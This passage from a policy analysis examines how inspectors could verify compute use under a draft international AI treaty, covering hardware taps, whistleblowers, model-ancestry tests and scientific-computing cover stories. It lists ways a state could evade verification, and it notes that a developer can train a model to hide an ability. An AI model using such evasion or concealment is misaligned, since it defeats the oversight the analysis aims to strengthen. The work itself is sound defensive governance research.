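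*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes taps that hash only the data entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors can later demand the data behind any hash. An optical splitter gives the state a copy of everything the taps send to the inspectors, so the state can confirm that they send only hashes. The taps would not reveal a training run inside the building, but they would make it hard to get the trained model out, provided that guards also stop anyone from carrying it out on a drive.

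### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine these and other methods into six "layers". Each would be largely independent of the others and could in principle verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Researchers have often broken such features, and flawed chips may need replacing |
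| Network taps | Data passing between chips | No complete method for interpreting it |
| Analogue sensors and re-running | Power readings and repeated samples of work | Imprecise, and requires trusted machines |
| Whistleblower programmes | Deliberate reports by staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Contradictions in what staff say | Staff may lie convincingly |
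| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues warn that the technical layers will probably remain open to evasion until engineers have done much more work on them. Relying on security features inside the chips could be expensive, since replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

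Adding devices to existing chips would be cheaper and faster. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on processor in under two years. Harack and colleagues estimate that designing, building and deploying such devices would take at least several months, but that a full system would take about five years.

### Keeping the records secret

Records detailed enough for inspectors to re-run a computation contain the model's parameters, the training code and customers' data. A rival who copied them could use the model without paying to train it.

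Harack and colleagues propose checking the records in a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and secure together. The state's own data centre would produce hashes of its work, using either devices in its network or security features that some AI chips already have. The state would then send encrypted records to the neutral site, where software would check them against the hashes and run the inspectors' tests. Neither side could see the other's data, and only the results would leave the site. Harack and colleagues say it is still unclear how costly and difficult the network devices would be to use at large scale.

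Both sides would still have to trust the chips in the neutral data centre. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, proposes that each side run the same check on its own machines and compare the answers. Confidential data would never leave the state's monitored facility, even in encrypted form. Governments may find that easier to accept than sending their most valuable models to a shared site. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 10,000 H100s at $30,000 each, those limits would be $30 million and $3 million.

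Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data, might eventually replace re-running. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that they could work for the largest training runs. Cankaya treats them as a backup until they mature.

Inspectors using a privacy-preserving check may learn only that a result did not match. The cause could be cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software. Cankaya warns that the system will not deter cheating if states can always blame a malfunction, but treating every bug as a violation would wreck the agreement. The parties would need to agree beforehand on how much more the state must reveal after each failed check.

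### What engineers have built

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes two projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods there and publishes the results, including failures. Sarbakysh and Moskvin add that a group called Ulyssean prototyped physical network taps in 2025.

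The data-centre tap in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* is still a design. A software simulation of part of it handled about 39 megabits per second, while one typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

Some narrower checks are closer to use. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants thought current methods could prove which version of a model is running. The UK's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have also demonstrated a privacy-preserving check. An article in Lawfare argues that such checks can protect secrets better than human inspectors, because programmers can write code that retains nothing beyond what the task requires. But the demonstration involved safety tests of a model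 by willing parties, and checking a month of a hostile government's work on 10,000 chips would be much harder.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Any of them might notice that a declaration is false. A technician might know that the 6,100 chips were not serving customers, and an engineer might know that managers wanted the outputs of an inference job for a secret training project.

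Staff who know that a declaration is false need a safe way to report it. A government can watch employees' computers and homes, so Baker and colleagues propose regular visits to a building that the inspectors control. Every relevant employee would go, and all visits would last the same amount of time, so the government could not tell who had reported something. Employees would see the declarations about their own work on a screen hidden from both sides' representatives, and could say whether the declarations were true. Rewards or asylum might encourage them to speak. The questions would stay within an agreed scope to protect unrelated secrets.

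Interviews can also expose a false account even when the people interviewed don't intend to reveal anything. If the state claims that the cluster was working through a backlog, inspectors could interview the engineers who scheduled the work separately and ask where the requests came from and why the software handled so few at a time. A group that had invented the backlog would need to give consistent answers to questions it had not expected.

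Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective, and note that both have strong precedents. Harack and colleagues consider them too unreliable for an agreement to depend on, though useful alongside other checks. How well they work depends largely on how many people know about the deception. A state can confine a secret project to a few loyal people, but faking power readings or altering network taps requires additional specialists, any of whom could reveal it.

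As AI systems do more of the engineering, a state could train a model with fewer people, which may leave fewer potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues expect that some managers and data-centre staff would remain. However, maintenance workers may know which machines were busy but not what they were computing.

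## When is fine-tuning or continued pretraining a credible explanation?

If inspectors establish that the 10,000 chips were used for training after all, the state can still say that its engineers were only adapting an existing model, perhaps by fine-tuning it for one task or continuing its pretraining on a large new body of text. This claim is about how much training took place and which model it started from. Measurements of the chips cannot confirm it, because fine-tuning and continued pretraining use the same operations as pretraining from scratch. Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier, for example, counts fine-tuning as training.

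The MIRI draft agreement allows up to 10²⁴ FLOP for training a new model but only 10²³ for further training of an existing one. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them, so governments cannot stop people from using them, but they can try to stop large modifications. Under these limits, a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would break the agreement if it continued training an existing model, but inspectors could approve it if it started from random weights. A state may therefore have a reason to hide that a run started from an existing model, as well as a reason to claim that it did.

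### How much text would explain the month?

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the approximate cost of a run is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Of the 4 FLOP in the backward pass, 2 carry the error back to the previous layer and 2 compute the correction to the parameter. Some fine-tuning freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on, which reduces the total compute by about a third. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

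The table applies the formula to a model with 70 billion parameters. The times are for 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation.

| Training text | FLOP | Time | Under the MIRI draft, for an existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 2 minutes | No approval needed |
| 24 billion | 10²² | 42 minutes | Approval and monitoring begin |
| 240 billion | 10²³ | 7 hours | Ban begins |
| 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10²³ | 30 hours | 4 times the limit |
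| 24 trillion | 10²⁵ | The whole month | 100 times the limit |

To account for the month's compute with one run, the state would have to show about 24 trillion tokens of training text, which is as much as developers use to pretrain a model from scratch. Meta reported about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, DeepSeek 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba about 36 trillion for Qwen3. The explanation is physically possible, but the state would be admitting to a run 100 times over the limit.

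A larger model would need less text to fill the month. With a trillion active parameters, it would take 1.7 trillion tokens, so inspectors have to know the model's size as well as the token count. Erben and colleagues describe two ways to measure training compute, from the hardware and its running time or from parameters and data, and suggest checking whether the two agree.

Reinforcement learning complicates the count because the formula covers only the tokens a model trains on, not those it generates. If a model generates ten tokens for every one it trains on, counting generation adds 20 FLOP per parameter to the 6 for training, which makes the run more than four times as large. The MIRI draft defines a training run as the whole process that optimises the parameters, which suggests that generation counts. Erben and colleagues recommend including all computation that directly contributes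 to parameter updates. A state that counted only the updates could report a run as lawful even though its full total exceeded the limit.

### How large these stages have become

Developers of open models have already trained existing models further on a scale that the draft would restrict or ban. The table gives three examples, with FLOP calculated from the formula. Llemma's training would have needed approval and monitoring, and the other two runs exceed the limit for existing models.

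| Model | Starting model | Further training text | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma 7B (2023) | Llama 2 7B | 750 billion tokens | 3 × 10²² |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (August 2025) | DeepSeek-V3 | 840 billion | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K2 | About 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ |

The figure for Llemma, a mathematics model, comes from *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). The other two token counts come from the developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Moonshot had pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the continuation used about as many tokens as the original run.

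Reinforcement learning has grown too. DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 chip-hours to turn DeepSeek-V3 into the reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. That was about 5% of the 2.7 million chip-hours used for V3's pretraining. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, the company reported that all training after pretraining used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. Scher and colleagues estimate that V3 took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a tenth of that is three times the draft's limit for existing models. In July 2025, xAI presented Grok 4 as having used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

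These precedents make it easier to believe a state that says it spent a month training an existing model further. They also show that this explanation should not excuse the run, because training after pretraining can now be as large as pretraining and can add major new abilities.

### Tracing a model to its ancestor

If the state says it started from a public model, inspectors can check whether its copy of the starting weights (the file of parameters) has the same hash as the published file. But training changes the weights, so a hash cannot connect the starting model to the finished one. To do that, inspectors have to compare the two models' parameters directly.

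This is possible because pretraining starts from random numbers, and *SeedPrints* reports that their traces remain detectable throughout training. Zhu and colleagues use the fact that the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary. Two models with separate random starts would have similar units in the same positions only by chance, but a descendant inherits its ancestor's order. The test matches each unit in one model to the most similar unit in the other, then calculates how likely the same order would be by chance. Among 21 models with the same architecture, it identified all 69 related pairs, including Llama 2 and Llemma, even though the further training amounted to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training budget.

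*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated 60 related pairs of models from 90 unrelated pairs without an error. Developers had trained some of the related models on up to 5.5 trillion further tokens. Inspectors can therefore often confirm that one model descends from another even after very heavy training, so confirming descent does little to show whether the training was light.

The distance between the starting and final weights gives a rough idea of how much further training was done. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) score models' similarity to Llama 2 from about 0 for unrelated models to 1 for an identical one. Llama 2's chat version, a light adaptation, scored 0.995. CodeLlama, which Meta made by extensive continued pretraining on code, scored 0.336. Seven models with separate origins all scored below 0.001.

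*Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) measures the distance between two models on a scale from 0 to about 1.57. The median distance between a model and its parent was 0.141 after fine-tuning and 1.441 after continued pretraining, while the median for unrelated models was 1.568. A state that claims light fine-tuning but presents a model at a distance of 1.4 from its stated parent would need to explain the mismatch. So would a state that claims 24 trillion tokens of further training but presents a model almost identical to its parent by this measure.

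Distance does not measure FLOP, however. Ritch found that in one small model's training, the squared distance closely followed the sum of the learning rates, the settings that control how far each step moves the parameters. So a state can choose a low learning rate and move the weights less for the same amount of computing. The measure also stops being informative after very heavy training, when a descendant looks almost like an unrelated model. Ritch did not test the method against deliberate deception.

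### A false ancestor

Researchers developed most of these tests to catch people who copy a model and deny it. Thakur and Khoury, for example, tried to disguise a model's descendants by shuffling and rescaling their internal units. Simpler comparisons then missed the relationship, but the score from their own test did not change. A state that wants to pass off a new model as a fine-tuned old one would instead want the test to find a relationship.

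A developer could secretly pretrain a model, make a slightly altered copy, and present the copy as the older model it started from. The two models would be related, so a test of descent would support the false claim, since most such tests give the same result whichever model came first.

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell which of two related models is the parent. The method adds a third model from the same family and compares the changes that lead from each candidate to the other two models. The changes from a parent to its children usually point in unrelated directions, while the changes from a child to its parent and to its sibling partly overlap, because both undo the child's own training. The method picked the right parent in 95.3% of decisions, but it was tested on models from ordinary developers, and a dishonest state could choose or manufacture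 the third model too. A public release of the starting model, or a hash of it that the inspectorate received before the run, is much better proof that the model is old.

The parties should also agree on the tests before a dispute arises. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. According to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), people argued about the number for days until someone compared it with the correlations between unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. No neutral party could rerun the analysis. Public records would not have settled the dispute, since more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, have no parent model listed.

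### Checkpoints, data, loss curves and test scores

Checkpoints saved during the run give partial evidence of what happened between the starting and finished models. Each checkpoint's weights should be close to the next one's, and the distances should fit the declared learning rate. Inspectors could re-run the training between a few checkpoints to check whether the declared data and code produce the later one from the earlier one. Even a complete set of genuine checkpoints does not show that the chips trained nothing else.

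Inspectors can check the claimed amount of training against data records. At two bytes per token, 24 trillion tokens fill only 48 terabytes, so an honest state would have little reason to discard them. The data should also fit the model's stated purpose. For example, a model for hospital records should not have been trained mainly on computer code. But a state can assemble a large dataset that its chips never processed, or pass the same text through the model several times and count each pass.

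A loss curve plots a model's prediction error during training, and its start is the most useful part. A model with random parameters assigns about equal probability to every token, so with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens its loss starts near 11.8, the natural logarithm of 128,000. A pretrained model starts far lower, often around 2 on ordinary text. A curve that starts near 11.8 therefore contradicts a claim of fine-tuning. A developer could fabricate the curve, so inspectors should calculate the loss themselves by running the saved checkpoints on the declared data.

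Capability tests before and after the run can show whether the result fits the stated aim. If the state says it adapted a model for translation, translation should improve, and a large gain in mathematics or programming would need another explanation. Test scores are poor evidence of how much compute was used. R1 became much better at reasoning than V3 with a small fraction of V3's compute, while a model can train on a trillion tokens of repetitive text and improve very little.

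### The EU's one-third rule

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that significantly modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's legal duties. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission generally presumes a modification is significant if it uses more than one third of the original model's training compute, but assesses each case individually.

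Companies often keep a model's training compute secret. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if the modifier cannot know or estimate that compute, a fixed threshold applies. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Another company could then train it on up to 5 trillion more tokens, using 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, without crossing the EU's one-third threshold. That is 21 times what the MIRI draft allows. The difference is reasonable, since the EU rule only determines who has to document and test a model, while the draft is meant to stop the model's abilities from growing.

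A ratio would be a poor limit for a treaty. It allows the most additional compute to whoever starts from the largest model, which is likely to be the most dangerous to improve. It also misses efficient training. The work that produced R1 used about 5% of V3's chip-hours, far below one third. Erben and colleagues warn more generally that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, partly because of reinforcement learning and other newer methods.

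### Many small runs

The state could better explain the compute as 1,000 separate fine-tuning jobs, each just under 10²² FLOP, than as one enormous run. If 100 jobs ran at a time on 100 chips each, every job would take about 70 hours and the whole set would fill the month. None would need approval under the draft. If each job used a more ordinary 1 billion tokens, the state would have to claim about 24,000 jobs, which only a busy commercial service could plausibly have run.

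The same total could also come from one long run split into shorter jobs. Engineers could train a model for just under 10²² FLOP, save it, start a new job from the saved copy, and repeat. After 11 jobs the model would have had more than 10²³ FLOP of training, and after 1,000, almost 10²⁵. They could also spread the jobs over several cloud providers. The draft's limits apply to each training run, and its articles on definitions and training have no explicit rule for adding up successive runs. Inspectors might argue that the chain is a single process, but an explicit rule to that effect would strengthen the draft.

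After 1,000 separate jobs for different customers, there should be 1,000 finished models, each close to the same base. In a chain, each model would be close to the one before it, and later models would be further from the base. Li and colleagues' method recovered the correct order in all five chains they tried, but it was only 82.4% accurate (averaged over the two types) at telling a parent and child from two siblings. A pattern across hundreds of models would therefore be much stronger evidence than a single pair. The state could still delete the chain and show inspectors a smaller set of genuine fine-tuned models, so the models it shows must account for the chip-hours.

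An agreement could close much of this gap by keeping a running total of compute for each model instead of each job. Every declaration would include the hash of the starting weights, the hash of the finished weights and the FLOP used to get from one to the other. Inspectors would add up the FLOP along each line of descent and apply the 10²³ limit to the sum. A developer could still fine-tune a separate model for each of a thousand customers, but couldn't get around the limit by running a thousand jobs in sequence on one model. Erben and colleagues' rule similarly counts all the compute that contributes to a model's parameter updates, though they note that frequent updates make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

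Merging models would complicate the compute total. Engineers can train several copies of a model separately and then average their parameters, which takes almost no compute and keeps some of what each copy learned. A cautious rule would count all the further training of these copies, the merged model's parents, toward its total. Bin Adil and Aamir show that inspectors could check the declared parents. Using a small sample of the weights from one public merge, Bin Adil and Aamir recovered the proportions to within 0.011 of the published recipe. The method needs the parents, or samples of their weights, for comparison.

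Distillation is a more serious loophole. A new model starts from random weights and learns to imitate an older model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues treat the two as independent, and in Thakur and Khoury's experiments such models scored 0.002, about the same as unrelated models. The running total would start again at zero, and the higher limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for new models would apply. Tests that compare outputs, like those in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), might reveal a resemblance. But Ritch found that unrelated models from the same laboratory also tend to behave alike, so a resemblance would not prove that one was distilled from the other. Inspectors would do better to ask where the new model's training text came from, and whether it appears among the outputs in the older model's inference records.

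## When is scientific computing a credible explanation?

The state might instead say that it used its 10,000 chips for science. That could mean conventional simulation, which works from known equations. The United States also simulates its nuclear weapons this way, because it no longer tests them. The MIRI draft agreement's training limits do not apply to simulations, however large.

A state that declares "scientific computing" could also mean that it trained an AI model on scientific data, such as protein sequences, genomes or weather records. The draft treats this like any other training, so the declaration could cover either a lawful weather simulation or a training run that breaks the main ban.

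### How scientists use a supercomputer

Supercomputer records show what inspectors should expect of a cluster that serves scientists. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni et al., 2025) analysed 75,703 jobs from March 2025 on Perlmutter, an American research machine with about 7,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs. About 85% of the jobs used a single server with four GPUs. Larger jobs typically took one to three hours, and the queue limited them to 48 hours. Even in the job sizes that made the best use of the GPUs, the GPUs were active less than half the time on average.

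Power use was low too. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (Cornelius, Cross and colleagues, 2025) covers a year of records from Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. The four A100s in a server typically drew about 400 watts together, a quarter of their maximum, and half of that draw was idle power.

If many scientists had been sharing the 10,000-chip cluster as they share Polaris, its chips might have drawn about 2 megawatts instead of 7. The high, steady power readings are therefore evidence against ordinary shared use. A single team running one huge simulation could have kept the chips much busier, but then the state should be able to name the team and the project.

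### Recognising a simulation by its power use

Average power is a poor way to tell simulation from AI. Govind, Bhalachandra and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Power Signatures of HPC Workloads*, found that simulations on Perlmutter typically drew more power than machine learning. Cankur and colleagues report that *Generic and ML Workloads in an HPC Datacenter* found the reverse. Changes in power over time are more informative. Govind and colleagues saw periodic swings in machine-learning jobs, which they attributed to transitions between full passes through the training data.

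Software can recognise particular programs from such patterns. In *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues measured a server's power at the wall socket 200 times a second while it ran a standard set of scientific test programs. Their classifier's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 98% on one version of the programs and 85% on a version that passes messages between processes, as large simulations do. The server ran one known program at a time and did not use its GPUs. Their work followed *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), which identified programs on a whole rack of servers with one power sensor.

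A state might also run a program that inspectors have never recorded. *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads* (2024), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reports identifying unknown kinds of job with over 85% accuracy. That is accurate enough to choose jobs for a closer look, but it would still misclassify many jobs on a machine that runs tens of thousands a month.

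A classifier can be highly accurate on supercomputer data without being able to separate AI from simulation. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), Tang, Chen and colleagues released records of 3,430 labelled jobs in 26 classes. Their best classifier chose the right class 93% of the time from one minute of GPU readings, but all 26 classes are neural networks, so it was never tested on simulations.

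The tests designed for AI agreements did include non-AI work. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 25 non-AI workloads with their current probe, and 65 of Rahman and Tajdari's 1,404 telemetry runs were scientific computing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) cautions that results from workload classifiers may not carry over to frontier AI in production. It suggests that cloud companies could collect customers' declarations as a reference point.

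Some honest scientific work has the same structure as training. Many weather centres set the starting conditions for a forecast by running their model forwards, comparing the result with recent observations, and working backwards to correct those conditions. A classifier could easily confuse this with training, though the draft would not count it as training because it adjusts estimates of temperature and wind instead of an AI's parameters.

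### The precision test

Simulations have traditionally used 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits, because rounding errors can build up over many steps. AI training tolerates much more rounding, so developers use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which chips process far faster. Chips have separate circuits for different formats and can record how often each is active. On the Perlmutter supercomputer, 44% of jobs used only the 64-bit circuits, and another 18% used the 64-bit circuits together with tensor units, which multiply grids of numbers.

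Article VII(4)(c) of the MIRI draft would let the coalition's technical body use this difference to separate AI from other work, by restricting the precision of chips. If it could lock 10,000 H100s to 64-bit arithmetic, each chip's peak speed would fall from 989 to 67 TFLOP/s. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then take 43 days instead of 2.9, giving inspectors much more time to notice it.

Newer chips make such a lock much more costly for scientists. Nvidia's B200 can do 37 TFLOP/s with 64-bit numbers, but its B300 can do only 1.2, compared with 4,500 in an 8-bit format. These figures come from Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura (2026), in *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization*, who describe a way to get 64-bit results from the 8-bit circuits:

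1. Software scales the numbers in two grids and converts them to large whole numbers.
2. It divides each whole number by a dozen or more small divisors that share no common factors, and keeps only the remainders.
3. The 8-bit circuits multiply the grids of remainders. The numbers are small enough that no rounding occurs.
4. Software combines the results to recover the full product.

For example, to multiply 17 by 23 with the divisors 7, 11 and 13, the chip would multiply the remainders 3 by 2, 6 by 1, and 4 by 10. Dividing those products by 7, 11 and 13 respectively leaves remainders of 6, 6 and 1. The only number from 0 to 1,000 with those remainders is 391, which is the right answer.

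Uchino and colleagues' method needs at least 12 divisors, with three 8-bit multiplications for each, or at least 36 in total. On a B300, its speed would be at most 125 TFLOP/s, about 100 times the chip's own 64-bit speed, and the other steps would reduce it further. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (Mukunoki, 2025) had already used 8-bit circuits for this purpose, and *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) uses 4-bit ones.

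Heavy use of 8-bit circuits no longer contradicts a claim that the compute was used for simulation. The claim is still more credible if 64-bit circuits were heavily used, because AI training gains little from the extra precision, though a state could run some 64-bit work as a decoy.

The test is also still somewhat useful for some kinds of simulation. Emulation speeds up the multiplication of large grids of numbers, which is common in quantum chemistry and materials science. A conventional weather model mostly updates each cell from its neighbours, and memory speed usually limits how fast it runs. Memory speed was the main limit for 81% of Perlmutter's jobs. If a state says it ran a conventional weather model, but the 8-bit circuits were busy all month, inspectors should ask which calculations used those circuits.

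### How much compute scientific models take

If the state says it trained a scientific model, inspectors can compare the claim with known examples. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GraphCast, which predicts the weather. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, generates proteins, and Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners, models DNA. The times in the table are for 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation.

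| Model | Training compute | Time | Under the MIRI draft, without an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | About 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 13 minutes | No approval needed |
| GraphCast (2023) | About 9 × 10²¹ | 36 minutes | No approval needed |
| ESM3 (2024) | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 days | Just above the ban |
| Evo 2 (2025) | About 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 6.5 days | Twice the limit |

EvolutionaryScale published the figure for ESM3. The figure for Evo 2 follows from its 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion training tokens. The other two are estimates based on the chips and training times Google DeepMind reported, assuming 40% utilisation.

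The cluster could have done about 10²⁵ FLOP in the month, enough to train GraphCast about 1,200 times. A state that says it trained one weather model would have to explain why it needed so much more compute. It might have trained many trial versions, but then it should have records of them. A large genome model would better explain the amount of compute, since the cluster could have trained Evo 2 fewer than five times in the month. But a state that gave this explanation would be admitting that the run broke the ban, unless the technical body had approved it.

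### Telling a narrow model from a general one

A model built for science can also have general capabilities. In 2022 Meta released Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter language model for science. Meta trained it mainly on papers, textbooks and other scientific text, but it could also write code and answer general questions. A state could truthfully describe a similar model as a research tool.

Training data is the best evidence of how narrow a model is. Evo 2 was trained on DNA sequences, and a model trained only on DNA cannot hold a conversation. Inspectors would have to check that the sequences are real, because ordinary text could be disguised as DNA. Four DNA letters have 256 possible combinations, enough to encode any byte of text. Comparing random samples with public genome databases would expose a crude disguise, but this check would work less well if the state said that the genomes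 came from its own unpublished collection.

Mixed data is harder to judge. If a tenth of the tokens in a month-long run of 10²⁵ FLOP were ordinary text and code, the model would have received 10²⁴ FLOP of general training, as much as the draft allows for a whole new model. Inspectors should therefore measure the amount of general data as well as its share.

Inspectors learn less from a network's architecture, the way its layers are arranged. GraphCast passes information between points on a map of the globe, a design that would suit a chatbot poorly, but ESM3 is a transformer, like most language models. Tang and colleagues' dataset included several networks for molecules, so telemetry may help to confirm an unusual architecture. It would not show whether a transformer was learning proteins or English.

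Tests on the finished model can contradict a false claim. If a supposed protein model can write working software, its training data must have included much more than proteins. Poor results are weaker evidence that the claim is true, because a developer can train a model to hide an ability. To check for this, inspectors could briefly fine-tune a copy on ordinary text and see whether it improves much faster than a model trained only on proteins would.

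### Why narrow biological models can be dangerous

A narrow model that cannot plan or do AI research may still help someone design a pathogen. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford fine-tuned Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria but not people. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses.

Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data as a precaution. Other researchers later fine-tuned a version of the model on human viruses and restored some of the missing ability. Such fine-tuning takes very little compute. For a model with 7 billion parameters, training on 100 million DNA letters takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than 1/2,000 of the amount at which the MIRI draft starts to require approval.

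The revoked US Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. ESM3 and Evo 2 would both have exceeded it. A lower threshold would make large biological models visible to inspectors, but it would not reveal the fine-tuning, with little compute, of a model that anyone can download. Developers and governments would have to control the danger from such fine-tuning in other ways, for example by restricting access to the most capable models or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

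### Who decides that an application is narrow?

The MIRI draft has two provisions for applied research. Article VIII(2) permits and encourages application-specific AI work that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities", including drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling. It does not raise the limits on training compute, so a developer would also need an exception under Article IV(4) for a run as large as Evo 2's. These exceptions cover medical technology, self-driving vehicles and "other activities deemed safe by the Director-General", who heads the technical body.

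Neither article explains how to tell whether a model advances general capabilities. Scher and colleagues let a division of the technical body set and change the boundaries of restricted research. They want the boundaries to be flexible because AI methods change quickly, and developers could design around a fixed definition. But the decision would then depend heavily on politics. The United States and China choose the Director-General together, and each can veto an exception. Either could block a rival's drug model by calling it general, or they could approve each other's doubtful projects. Other countries would have no veto.

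Published criteria would reduce this problem. The technical body could set a maximum amount of general text and code in the training data, name the tests that a finished model must undergo, and give reasons for each decision. An exception could also specify the dataset and a ceiling on FLOP, so inspectors could check the run against both. Biological risk should be a separate criterion, because Article VIII(2) covers only general capabilities and a model for designing viruses might pass.

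The draft is also unclear about further training of existing scientific models. Article IV(4) mentions exceptions for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and easier approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, but it does not mention the separate limit of 10²³ for further training. A laboratory that wanted to train Evo 2 further with 2 × 10²³ FLOP could not tell from the text whether it could get permission.

### What a credible file would contain

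Allocation records are a good place to start. Operators of large public supercomputers usually award time to research teams that apply months ahead, so their records show who planned to do what before anyone noticed an anomaly. An inspector can compare the hours awarded with the hours the chips were busy.

Job logs show whether the planned work took place. On Polaris, the scheduler records each job's user, project, start and end times, and servers, while a separate system measures the GPUs every five seconds. The two sets of records have to match on which servers were busy and when. At that level of detail, a month of measurements from 10,000 chips would take about 300 gigabytes, so an honest operator could easily keep them.

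Names in the logs prove little by themselves. *A Practical Two-Stage Framework for GPU Resource and Power Prediction* (2026) lists the accounting fields on Perlmutter, where users choose their own job names. In *Longitudinal Data Analytics of HPC Systems and Applications*, Cankur looked for machine-learning jobs on Perlmutter by searching users' submitted commands for 18 keywords, such as "transformer" and "pytorch". Cankur warns that this method can miss machine-learning jobs and count other jobs by mistake. A state that wanted to hide training would avoid such words.

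Real logs also show idle chips. On Perlmutter, 12% of the jobs with four GPUs left three of them unused. A log in which thousands of scientists kept every chip busy all month would therefore be suspicious.

The file should name the scientists, so that inspectors can interview them separately about their methods and results. Published papers help confirm that a team exists and has used such methods before, but papers may appear a year or more after the computing, and failed projects often produce none. A weapons laboratory may be unwilling to provide names or papers.

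Outputs are the most direct evidence, but they need checking. A dated weather forecast used to be good evidence that a large simulation had run. GraphCast can now produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, so a state could publish daily forecasts while using its cluster to train other AI models. Inspectors should ask for the simulation code and for copies of the simulated atmosphere saved at regular intervals. They could then re-run short stretches between copies and check that the results match. Over longer stretches, tiny rounding differences would grow until even a re-run of a genuine simulation no longer matched.

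## Who must explain compute used by private firms and foreign cloud customers?

A state asked about its 10,000 chips might also reply that a private company or a foreign customer was using them, and that the state does not know what that user ran. Most data centres are private, so this reply would often be true, but it would not always be enough.

### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

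The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as customary law. A state is responsible for a breach if the conduct counts as its own and violates one of its obligations. What its ministries, army and courts do always counts. A private company's conduct counts mainly in three situations:

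- The law gives the company governmental powers and it is using them, as when a private firm runs a prison (Article 5).
- The company acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control (Article 8).
- The state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own (Article 11).

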